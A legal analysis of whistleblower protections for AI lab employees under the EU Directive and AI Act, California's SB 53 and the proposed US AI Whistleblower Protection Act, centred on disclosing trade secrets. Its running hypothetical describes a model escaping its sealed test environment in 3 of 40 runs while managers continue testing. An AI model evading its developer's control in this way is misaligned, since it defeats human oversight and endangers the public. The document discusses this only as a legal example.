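An employee does not have to report internally first. Article 10 lets her go straight to an authority, although member states must encourage internal reporting where it could work and she sees no risk of retaliation. Public disclosure has conditions of its own. Article 15 opens the following routes:

- She reported to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Authorities have up to three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. A company has up to three months from acknowledging an internal report.
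- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

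The route to public disclosure through unanswered reports is narrower than the last resort in the Right to Warn letter. In the EU, 30 days of silence from the company, as in Saunders's example, would not be enough, because the employee must also have gone to an authority. But the Directive deals better with a company that replies on day 29 and simply disagrees, because its recitals call for judging the response by objective criteria, including whether anyone properly investigated the breach. An authority's decision that a breach was clearly minor can count as appropriate action, so a whistleblower cannot go to the press merely because she dislikes the outcome.

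The engineer would probably rely on the danger route, because a model that can break into other organisations' systems might well pose an imminent danger, and she would not need to wait for anyone. She must still meet the necessity condition for everything she publishes. The score and the memo could be necessary to convince the public that a breach occurred. The prompts would be much harder to justify, even if disclosing that test method to an official had been necessary. The same would be true under the letter's last resort.

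### National versions and employees outside the EU

Section 6 of Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 allows a person to pass a trade secret to a competent reporting office, or disclose it publicly, if she had sufficient reason to believe that this was necessary to uncover a breach, that the information was true, and that it concerned a breach the statute covers. These conditions closely follow the Directive, but German law defines a trade secret more narrowly, because the owner must have a legitimate interest in keeping the information secret. An engineer in Berlin might therefore argue that the memo was never a trade secret.

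Member states may also go beyond the EU minimum. Since before the AI Act, France has protected reports of a threat to the general interest even when no law has been broken. An employee in Paris who warns of a danger that no rule prohibits may have protection that a colleague elsewhere in the EU lacks.

The drafting of Article 87 creates another uncertainty. When the EU adopted its regulations on digital markets and crypto-assets, it added them to the Directive's annex of covered laws, but the consolidated text of December 2024 does not include the AI Act among the amendments to that annex. A company could therefore argue that a report about the AI Act falls outside a national statute that lists the covered laws one by one and has not been updated. The employee could reply that Article 87 applies directly, whatever the national list contains, because it is part of a regulation. Her reply seems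 stronger, but she might be the first to test it in court.

Employees outside the EU have the least protection. The AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An engineer in San Francisco can therefore report a breach of Article 55 to the AI Office. But if her employer sued her in California, the court would ordinarily apply American law, and the Directive places duties only on EU member states. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, drew a parallel with the United States, where regulators accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them. Since American companies run several of the leading AI laboratories, many of the people who know most about their models can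 use the EU's reporting channel but lack the Directive's protection.

### Judging necessity in advance

The best argument for the EU rule is that, unlike a trade secret exception, it does not require employees to work out what counts as a trade secret. An engineer can assume that everything in her folder is a trade secret and ask which parts an official needs to see the breach. She is well placed to answer because she knows her test environment better than a lawyer would.

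The rule also protects companies. Authorities may use the secrets only as far as proper follow-up requires, and an employee who adds unrelated code to her report has no immunity for disclosing it. Companies therefore still have a legal remedy against leaks disguised as whistleblowing. But they can no longer keep evidence of a breach from the authorities by calling it a trade secret.

The main objection is that the engineer has to judge what is necessary before anyone has investigated. She does not know what the authority has already learned, how the company will explain the result, or whether the official can interpret a test score. The authority may close the case if she sends too little, and she may be sued over the surplus if she sends too much. A cautious person will send less than the investigation needs, because a thin report mostly harms the public, while she would bear the consequences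 of an excessive one herself.

The reasonable grounds standard gives a whistleblower some protection if she misjudges which files are needed to reveal a breach. A court should ask what she could reasonably have believed when she made the report, so a document that later proved useless can still qualify. Member states must also offer free and independent advice to people considering a report. But an adviser who has not seen the files can explain the condition but not say which files meet it, and showing him the files may itself be a disclosure that needs a justification. If the company sues, she will still need a lawyer, and it may take several years for a judge to confirm that her belief was reasonable.

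How much this matters depends on what she wants to send. Few employees would have reason to hesitate over a test score or a memo recording the company's decision, because both are closely tied to the breach. Source code is harder, because the flaw may lie in twenty lines of a program with thousands, and the engineer may not know which twenty. She could describe the flaw, offer the code and wait for the authority to ask for it. The model weights almost certainly fall outside the rule, since she would struggle to explain why a report about a leaking environment needed them.

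## California's SB 53: a whistleblower section silent on trade secrets

In California, the engineer with the leaking test environment could probably send trade secrets to the Attorney General without losing her job, provided the material itself showed a grave danger or a breach of SB 53. Some doubt remains because SB 53's whistleblower section does not mention trade secrets, and no court appears to have decided what that omission means. A colleague whose job does not involve safety has much less protection, because she must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which lets employers punish people who break the confidentiality of trade secrets.

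### Who may disclose, and to whom

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code. Under section 1107.1(a), which FindLaw reproduces, a frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from disclosing certain information. It also may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing it. If the engineer's non-disclosure agreement forbade her to tell the Attorney General about the leak, the company could not enforce that clause. The section contains no immunity, so whether the company could sue her under trade secret law depends on other rules, including a federal immunity.

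A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* names only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. The number has probably grown since then.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harmful thefts of model weights and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. An engineer who runs a sealed test environment would probably qualify, because part of her job is to prevent a loss of control. The definition is less clear for other staff. The institute thinks a court could read it to cover everyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help to guard the weights, or only the team that deals with catastrophic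 risks.

The definition does not cover contractors, although the institute thinks those who work full-time for one developer on long contracts could argue that they are employees. The chapter does not mention former employees either. An exit agreement that gagged a departing safety researcher should still be unlawful, because she would sign it while the company employed her. Her position would be weaker if the company punished her for a report she made a year after leaving.

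The engineer may take her information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, complains that the statute does not specify which Attorney General it means or whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The first uncertainty matters little because the U.S. Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway, and the statute almost certainly means California's Attorney General, since covered employees may use that office's whistleblower hotline. The doubt about Congress is more serious, and the Institute for Law & AI shares it.

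The list does not include journalists, even if the danger is imminent. It also excludes independent experts, so the engineer could ask an outside specialist only general questions that reveal no confidential information.

### The danger a report must disclose

The engineer can be mistaken, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk.

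Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
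- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

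The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold, and that a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate incidents might too. A human-directed cyberattack falls outside the definition no matter how many people it hurts. The wording of section 1107.1 leaves another gap, because an attack that destroyed $2 billion of property without endangering anyone could be a catastrophic risk but would be hard to call a danger to public health or safety.

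This high threshold gives the engineer a reason to disclose more detail. The 4 May result shows that the model can evade control, but not that an escape could injure more than 50 people. To support that claim, she would want to add the model's scores on attacking hospital networks or power grids, which the company guards more closely than the fact that its environment leaks.

The transparency rules give her an easier route because they have no harm threshold. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the company's framework commits it to stop testing after any escape, the manager's memo would disclose a violation even if it didn't estimate casualties.

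Work for the federal government weakens both routes. Under the statute, lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, according to the text on AGORA. If the company tested its model's hacking ability for a federal agency under a contract that barred staff from revealing the results, it could argue that section 1107.1 did not protect the engineer for reporting them.

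### Which files disclose a danger

Section 1107.1 protects an employee who discloses information if she has reasonable cause to believe that "the information discloses" a covered danger or violation. A court could apply this test to her report as a whole or to each file. If the court tested only the whole report, she could put the company's training recipe in the same folder as her test results and claim protection for everything. Courts are unlikely to accept that, so a careful employee would assume that each file has to disclose something about the danger or violation.

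This differs from the EU's necessity condition in borderline cases. If two memos record the decision to carry on testing, the engineer could send both in California because each discloses it, whereas in the EU the company could call the second one unnecessary. Supporting material is harder to justify in California. The logs of the 37 runs in which the model stayed inside disclose no danger, but nobody can check the rate of 3 in 40 without them. In the EU she could say that the official needs them, but in California she would have to argue that all 40 logs are a single piece of information. That argument is sensible for the logs, but weaker for a manual on how to read them and weaker still for the source code of the whole environment.

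An employee who sends a file her report did not need keeps her protection for the rest of the report, but she may give the company a lawful reason to dismiss her. In court she would first have to show that her protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". It might succeed if she sent the training recipe, but probably not if she left one irrelevant page in a long document.

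The company could also object to how the engineer got the files. Section 1107.1 protects disclosing information but does not mention copying it, whereas the EU's Directive covers both. The company could therefore say that it dismissed her for a separate offence, moving files to a personal drive. A court might answer that she could not disclose a document without copying it. She would run less risk by describing the file to the Attorney General and explaining where the company keeps it.

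### The exception in the general statute

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report violations of law to a government agency or to someone in the company who can investigate. In a court filing, the state's Labor Commissioner (2021) traced the section to a 1984 statute.

Section 1102.5 also has a trade secret exception. Under subdivision (g), as reproduced in Justia's *Section 1102.5* (2024), the section does not apply to employers' rules that keep "trade secret information" confidential, or to employers' actions against employees who breach that confidentiality. A company can therefore forbid its staff to give trade secrets to a government agency and can punish those who do. The same exception covers confidential communications with lawyers and doctors.

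If an employee reports a violation and attaches a trade secret, the exception allows the company to dismiss her for disclosing the secret but not for making the report. The company would still have to prove that the disclosure, not the report, caused the dismissal, but the fact that she disclosed a trade secret makes that much easier.

### Does the silence protect trade secrets?

Other parts of SB 53 provide the strongest evidence that legislators meant to let covered employees disclose trade secrets. The Attorney General and the state's Office of Emergency Services must "strongly consider any risks related to trade secrets" before passing covered employees' reports or companies' incident reports to other parts of government. This instruction would have little purpose for employees' reports if they could not properly contain trade secrets. The Attorney General must also keep trade secrets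 out of the annual summary of employees' reports.

The wording of section 1107.1 supports the same view. Its drafters borrowed much of section 1102.5, including the test of whether "the information discloses" something, but not subdivision (g). SB 53 protects trade secrets in four other places, so the drafters knew how to do it. The legislature also asked courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes.

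A company would rely on section 1107.1(b), which bars developers from making contracts that prevent a covered employee from making "a disclosure protected under Section 1102.5". Under section 1102.5(g), that protection does not cover an employee punished for revealing a trade secret, so a contract that bans only the disclosure of trade secrets does not breach section 1107.1(b). The company could argue that legislators who respected trade secrets in section 1107.1(b) are unlikely to have ignored them in section 1107.1(a).

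The two subdivisions are better read as covering different reports. Subdivision (a) covers reports about catastrophic risk and SB 53's transparency rules, while subdivision (b) covers everything else that section 1102.5 protects, such as a safety engineer's report that her employer is misusing customers' data. The trade secret exception would apply to her report, but nothing in subdivision (b) extends it to a report about catastrophic risk.

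The company has two other arguments. The first is that SB 53 has a clause stating that it does not relieve anyone of duties under other law or limit existing rights and remedies, and an employee's duty to keep trade secrets is one of those duties. This clause may help the company a great deal if it sues, but it helps less in defending a dismissal, because section 1107.1 is a new limit on an employer's right to dismiss people. The second is that section 1107.1 does not mention lawyer-client privilege either. If leaving out the trade secret exception removed it, leaving out the one for legal advice would apparently remove that too, and no court would want covered employees to send the company's legal advice to the state. But privilege has its own basis in California's Evidence Code and does not depend on section 1102.5(g).

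### How the bill changed

The draft of 27 March 2025, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), contained no trade secret exception, and the drafting history does not show that anyone removed one. The draft covered more people than the final act, including corporate officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on managing the risks. It set the harm threshold at more than 100 people, and it prohibited only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that silenced employees, without mentioning contracts.

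That omission was serious because broad non-disclosure agreements often restrict nearly every disclosure the law does not explicitly protect, according to a letter from the bill's sponsors and allied groups quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By July the bill covered contracts. That version also protected outside organisations that help developers assess catastrophic risk, and the employees of those organisations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

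The Assembly narrowed the bill in early September. The amendments were so extensive that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had to hear it again on 11 September, as its chair explained in the transcript on CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that "covered employee" replaced "employee". In a second analysis, which has the same title as the July one, the committee warned that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had lost their protection. The harm threshold fell from 100 people to 50, which helped whistleblowers. But the enacted text also requires a "specific and substantial danger", whereas in July it was enough that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk.

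Companies' worries about trade secrets seem to have contributed to this narrowing. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had pressed the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. If his account is right, legislators responded to the companies' concern by limiting who could disclose information rather than what they could disclose, which would explain why covered employees have no trade secret exception. But this is one participant's account, and Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details.

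The committees' analyses give mixed evidence of what legislators intended. The Senate committee wrote that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models "without insider information", which is a good reason to let insiders disclose technical detail. But its summary of section 1102.5 left out the trade secret exception, as did both Assembly summaries, so some legislators may never have considered it. The text of SB 53 still favours covered employees, but a company could reasonably argue that the bill's silence on trade secrets was not deliberate.

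### Covered and uncovered employees

SB 53 preserves the rights that other employees have under section 1102.5, including the right to report violations of SB 53 itself, so there are two levels of protection at the same company.

| | Covered employee, section 1107.1 | Any employee, section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | Violation of any law, including SB 53 |
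| Recipients outside the company | Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
| Restrictions the employer may not impose | Rules, policies and contracts | Rules and policies |
| Trade secrets | Not mentioned | Employer may protect them and punish employees who reveal them |

Suppose one of the engineer's colleagues prepares training data and has no safety duties. Someone shows her the memo about the 4 May result. If she thinks the escape is dangerous but sees no violation of law, neither section protects her. If she realises that the company has broken its published framework, section 1102.5 protects her when she reports that to the Attorney General. She could probably attach the memo, because it is confidential but hardly a trade secret. If she attached the test method, the company could treat it as a trade secret and dismiss her. The engineer would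 probably keep her job if she sent the test method to the Attorney General.

A covered employee can also lose the advantage by reporting to the wrong recipient. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports of safety incidents, but it is not among the recipients listed in section 1107.1. If the engineer sent her evidence there, she would have to rely on section 1102.5. She would then need to report a violation of law, and the trade secret exception would apply.

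Tying protection to job title is odd. The legislators may have thought that safety staff would better judge what an official needs, but someone on another team may find the evidence, and sending the same document to the Attorney General is no more dangerous to the company when that person does it.

### The employers' case for an exception

The employers' main argument is that a company cannot recover a secret once it leaks. In September 2025, three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the legislature that the state would need to protect developers' information from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. They argued that without "ironclad safeguards", the bill's transparency requirements could make people less safe. They were objecting to the requirement that large developers send summaries of risk assessments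 to the Office of Emergency Services. But the argument applies even more strongly to raw documents from an employee, because the company cannot remove sensitive material first.

The groups also objected to rewriting whistleblower law for a single industry. They wrote that section 1102.5 already covered AI companies and that its scope is clear because it is tied to illegal conduct. They argued that a rule based on danger would be open to interpretation, since researchers working on new technology often disagree about what is risky. In the part of the letter that the Assembly committee printed, they did not ask for a trade secret exception in section 1107.1. But if the legislature had left whistleblowers to existing law, as they wanted, the exception in section 1102.5 would have applied to everyone. They also wrongly claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report dangers to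 public health. The Act protects reports of fraud and securities violations.

A company could also argue that officials do not need the secret at the start. The engineer could describe the danger, and the Attorney General could then demand the documents from the company, which could ask for confidential treatment. This is a good argument where the company may have broken a law. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where no law has been broken. If the engineer reports a catastrophic risk that violates no rule, the office may be unable to obtain the file and may see only what she attaches. An exception would therefore do the most damage to the kind of report that SB 53 newly protects.

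Anthropic, however, raised no objection about trade secrets in its letter of support, which was printed in the same committee analysis and listed clear whistleblower protections among the bill's requirements.

### Redactions and the incident form

SB 53 is much more explicit about trade secrets in companies' own publications. A developer may redact the documents it has to publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Wiener sought to reassure companies by telling a committee that developers could redact their safety protocols to protect trade secrets, according to a transcript on CalMatters. The trade groups thought the law should not require developers to disclose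 any such information in the first place.

A redaction can hide what an employee needs to report. Suppose the engineer's company publishes a summary of its tests claiming that the model never left its environment, and redacts the detailed results as a trade secret. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The redacted results would show that the company's claim is false. The engineer can send them to the Attorney General if section 1107.1 has no trade secret exception. If it has one, the company could conceal a false statement by labelling the evidence a trade secret, at least until a court examined the label.

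The state's incident form, by contrast, requires hardly any technical detail. The Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The statute does not require the "detailed description" mentioned in the second Assembly analysis. On the engineer's scale of disclosure, a completed form discloses the bare concern and one or two facts.

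The form would not help her much anyway. Most of the incidents it covers require actual harm, and nobody was hurt on 4 May. The office must review incident reports from developers but may ignore reports from the public. Even so, the form shows that someone can alert the state without disclosing a trade secret. A company could use this to argue that attachments are unnecessary, but section 1107.1 does not require them to be necessary.

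### Criticism, and the law since 2025

Critics have focused on whom the law protects and for what. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, both backed an early draft and regretted the final version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a crystal ball to predict a specific amount of damage. Luskin thinks the undefined terms will produce endless litigation, and notes that the statute does not specify remedies such as back pay and compensatory damages.

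SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a danger before harm occurs, as Wiener correctly told the San Francisco Public Press. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but it must be above the very high threshold. The newspaper reported that, with few exceptions, the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt, a common criticism that goes too far. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident do require actual harm, but they determine which employees count as covered and what companies must report.

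The Institute for Law & AI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000, which would not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The fine may not even apply, because it is in section 1102.5 and covers violations of "this section". While the bill was pending, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* asked legislators to clarify whether it would apply, but the final text does not settle the question. AIWI also wanted a safe way for whistleblowers to get outside technical and legal help, which legislators did not add. It would have let the engineer ask someone which files to send.

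An employee who sues can recover attorney's fees and ask for an early injunction. The judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend an injunction once it is granted. An employee whose company says it dismissed her over a trade secret could therefore be back at work while the court decides whether the material was a trade secret.

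As of December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted section 1107.1, and the legislature does not appear to have amended it. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. The first official evidence of how often employees use the section may come in 2027, when the Attorney General must start sending the legislature and the governor an annual summary of covered employees' reports.

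## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: any lawful act of providing information

If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as Senator Grassley introduced it, the engineer and her colleague who prepares training data would have the same protection. Either could take files to a regulator or a member of Congress, including files that show no danger by themselves but help to explain one. But neither could be sure of keeping her job if the files contained trade secrets, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" and does not define "lawful".

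### People, reports and recipients

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Its definition of an employer includes almost anyone in commerce who pays such people for work. OnLabor, a labour law blog, notes that this definition extends beyond frontier developers and even beyond AI labs. The bill could protect a nurse who warns that her hospital ignores dangerous errors in its diagnostic software. The ban on retaliation applies to the terms of "post-employment", so it probably bars a company from cancelling a former employee's equity because she went to a regulator.

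The bill would not cover some well-placed witnesses. Researchers at independent organisations sometimes test a developer's unreleased model under a partnership rather than a paid contract. Gitau and colleagues note that these researchers have no employment relationship with the developer, so the bill would not protect them if the developer retaliated. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom an employer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

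An employee may report an "AI security vulnerability", which is a security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. She may also report an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to national security or to the public's health or safety.

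Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for its danger category. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers the category particularly significant because whistleblower law often protects only reports of illegal conduct, a limit the Right to Warn signatories also complained about.

The leaking test environment fits this category better than the one for security vulnerabilities, because the model got out without anyone breaking in. The engineer could argue that the leak is also a security vulnerability, since a model with access to the open internet might copy its own files to a server where a stranger could take them, and the bill requires only that a lapse "could potentially" have such a result. But her case would be stronger if she reported the danger and the manager's decision to continue testing. The memo is her best evidence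 that the company failed to respond.

Breaches of federal law are a narrow category here because Congress has passed few laws about AI safety. A developer that ignores its own published safety framework violates SB 53 but probably no federal statute, so the bill would not protect an employee who reported only that breach. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws as well. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would also cover reports that an employer has ignored its internal safety protocols. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024, which employees described to the press.

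An employee may give information to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, which removes the doubt about Congress that SB 53 leaves. Within the company, she may give it to a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. The bill does not specify whether state agencies count. On a plain reading they do, since California's Attorney General, for example, runs a law enforcement agency. But Luskin describes the list as federal, and Gitau and colleagues think state regulators and attorneys general would have to be added. Journalists and outside experts are not on the list.

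### How far "regarding" reaches

The bill would bar employers from retaliating against a covered individual "because of any lawful act" done "in providing information regarding" a vulnerability or violation. The words "trade secret" and "confidential information" do not appear in the text published by the U.S. Congress, so the bill has neither a trade secret exception like the one in California's general whistleblower statute nor an express permission like the EU's.

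The Act's word "regarding" covers more than SB 53's wording, which protects an employee only if she reasonably believes that the information itself discloses a danger or violation. The logs of the 37 uneventful runs, the manual for reading them and the test environment's source code are all plainly information regarding the leak. Unlike in the EU, the engineer would not have to show that an official needed any of these, and she could send two memos that record the same decision.

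Still, sending the company's training recipe would not count as providing information about the leak, even in the same folder, because the recipe has nothing to do with it. The spreadsheet that also holds the training mix is a harder case. The safe course, as in the EU, is to delete the tab with the mix before sending the spreadsheet.

The bill excuses reasonable mistakes about the company's conduct. If the engineer reasonably believes that the company failed to respond to a danger, she keeps her protection even if a court later finds the response adequate. Luskin calls this a good faith standard, but the wording is stricter, since an honest belief can still be unreasonable. The bill does not expressly protect an employee who wrongly thinks that a file relates to the danger. The EU's reasonable grounds test does protect that kind of mistake. It has to, because the EU requires necessity, which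 is much harder to judge than relevance.

The bill separately protects lawful assistance with an investigation by Congress or an agency. If the engineer reported in stages, as she could in the EU, she could hand over the test method as assistance once an official asked for it. Copying may also be easier to defend than under SB 53, which protects only disclosure, because an act done "in providing information" could include saving a file to a personal drive in order to send it.

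### What "lawful" may take back

A company that dismissed the engineer for sending the test method could argue that the bill did not protect her, because she had broken trade secret law and her act was therefore not lawful. If a court agreed, the wide reach of "regarding" would not help her. She might do worse than under California's general statute, which lets a company punish the disclosure of a secret but not the report that came with it. If she sent the concern and the test method in one email, the company could call the whole email a single unlawful act. A court could find that stating the concern was lawful and only attaching the test method was not, but the bill has no rule for separating the two.

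How much the word "lawful" limits the protection depends on which laws it refers to. It cannot sensibly require compliance with the employee's contract. If breaking a non-disclosure agreement made a report unlawful, an employer could remove the protection by having staff sign one, but section 3(c) of the bill forbids waiving the protection by contract.

Trade secret law, however, applies without any agreement, so section 3(c) does not overcome the company's argument. The engineer would have to show that some other rule permitted the disclosure, and the limited federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may do so. She could instead argue that "lawful" excludes only acts such as hacking a server or stealing a colleague's laptop. That reading gives the word a meaning without defeating the bill's purpose of getting information from companies to the government. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses the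 same phrase, so judges could draw on earlier cases. In disputes over documents, they have considered factors such as how the employee obtained them and who received them.

If disclosing a file is a crime, the bill does not protect the disclosure under any reading of "lawful". For example, if a federal agency had classified the results of 4 May, the bill would almost certainly not protect sending them to an official without the right clearance.

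### Reports that are technical detail from the start

An employee can usually choose how much detail to include when she reports a concern, but she may not have that choice with a security vulnerability. Suppose someone on the company's infrastructure team discovers that a former contractor's account still has access to the server where the model weights are stored. A report saying only that the weights are not safe would give an official almost no useful information. A useful report would name the server and the account and explain how the account gives access to the server, and someone could use those same details to steal the model.

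The company would probably claim, plausibly, that the layout of its security is a trade secret. If "lawful" excluded every disclosure of a trade secret, the bill would protect few reports of security vulnerabilities specific enough for anyone to act on, even though it gives such reports their own category. This is the best argument from the text that "lawful" should be read as a narrow limit. The company could answer that she can describe the kind of fault, an old account that nobody closed, and leave out the address. That would work here, but not for a subtle flaw in the encryption, because describing the flaw would reveal it.

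She would at least not have to show that the company had responded badly. The bill requires that only for dangers, not for security vulnerabilities, so it would protect her even if the company closed the account the same afternoon. But the bill doesn't explain how to send such material safely, and an ordinary email to a congressional office could create a new vulnerability, so she should ask for a secure channel before sending the details.

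### Section 3(c): a waiver rule that comes into play late

Under section 3(c), no "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" can waive or alter the rights and remedies in the bill. An employee who suffers retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue for a jury trial in federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An employer could not use an exit agreement to make her give up these rights, or require her to go through arbitration first.

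The bill as written doubles back pay, but courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Doubling back pay might therefore leave out much of what a senior employee stands to lose.

The larger weakness of section 3(c) is that it applies only after an employee has reported and the company has punished her. It does not prohibit a company from writing a confidentiality clause that appears to ban reports to regulators, or from reminding staff of that clause every year. An employee who believes the clause and keeps quiet has suffered no retaliation, so she has no grounds for a complaint. Gitau and colleagues say the provision protects people who know their rights and are willing to take the risk, while a larger group stays silent.

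### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, support the bill but want Congress to amend it. To address the problem of timing, they propose a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule makes it unlawful to impede anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, whether or not a particular employee was deterred. The SEC has repeatedly used it against contract terms. The anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the agency to enforce this kind of rule in 2024.

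Their version would forbid employers to impede or discourage protected reports, including by "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that staff could reasonably understand to prohibit such reports. A company would break the law by keeping such a clause in its contracts, even if no one had reported anything. SB 53 already bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but only for covered employees.

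A ban of this kind needs an enforcer other than the employees it helps, because they are the ones who never come forward. The SEC can bring its own cases under Rule 21F-17, whereas the bill relies on individuals to complain. Gitau and colleagues also propose letting the Department of Labor fine organisations up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation of the ban on retaliation. If Congress adopted both ideas, it should make clear that the fine also applies to contracts that impede reports.

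The ban would protect employees less when they disclose technical detail than when they report concerns, because it would cover only "protected activity", which would still mean a lawful act. An employee would no longer need to fear her contract, but she would still have to consider whether trade secret law allowed her to send the test method.

They would also protect public disclosure in any of these situations:

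- she has reported internally or to an authority, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
- she reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Disclosures involving classified information would not qualify. These conditions resemble the EU's, but an unanswered internal report would be enough. The employee in Saunders's example who waits 30 days and then calls a reporter might therefore qualify. Gitau and colleagues did not add a necessity condition or mention trade secrets. If the "lawful act" wording also applied to public disclosure, an employee could give a newspaper the memo but probably not the test method, since publishing a trade secret is much harder to defend than sending it to an official.

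They describe direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented in American law. That is true of most statutes covering private companies, but the Whistleblower Protection Act can protect federal employees who go to the press, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 in the case of an air marshal. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could move quickly if insiders were free to raise the alarm. Companies worried about their secrets may not find disclosure less burdensome than regulation.

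The last of these changes would delete "failure to appropriately respond" and leave "substantial and specific danger", which courts have interpreted for three decades in cases about federal employees. Gitau and colleagues object that the first phrase has no settled meaning, that it would make whistleblowers establish both a danger and a poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. The burden is lighter than they suggest, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief on each point. But on a literal reading, the requirement of a failure to respond leaves the first person to notice a danger unprotected when she tells her supervisor, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

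The phrase also encourages employees to disclose more. To show a danger, the engineer needs the test result, but to show a poor response she also needs the memo or other records of what managers knew and decided. Deleting the phrase would let her leave those records out.

### The sponsors' case and the employers' objections

The sponsors' case is mainly about contracts. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) says restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage reports to the federal government. Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about their products' harms than regulators and the public do. In *Senator*, Schweller (2025) reports that Grassley called non-disclosure agreements a way to cover up wrongdoing that a business wants to keep "within the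 business".

Neither senator explained in those statements what should happen to trade secrets. Coons has chaired the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property, so he is unlikely to have overlooked them. The sponsors may have thought existing trade secret law dealt with the question, or they may have wanted to avoid an argument with the industry. Grassley described the bill as protecting a "legally protected disclosure", which is as circular as the bill's text.

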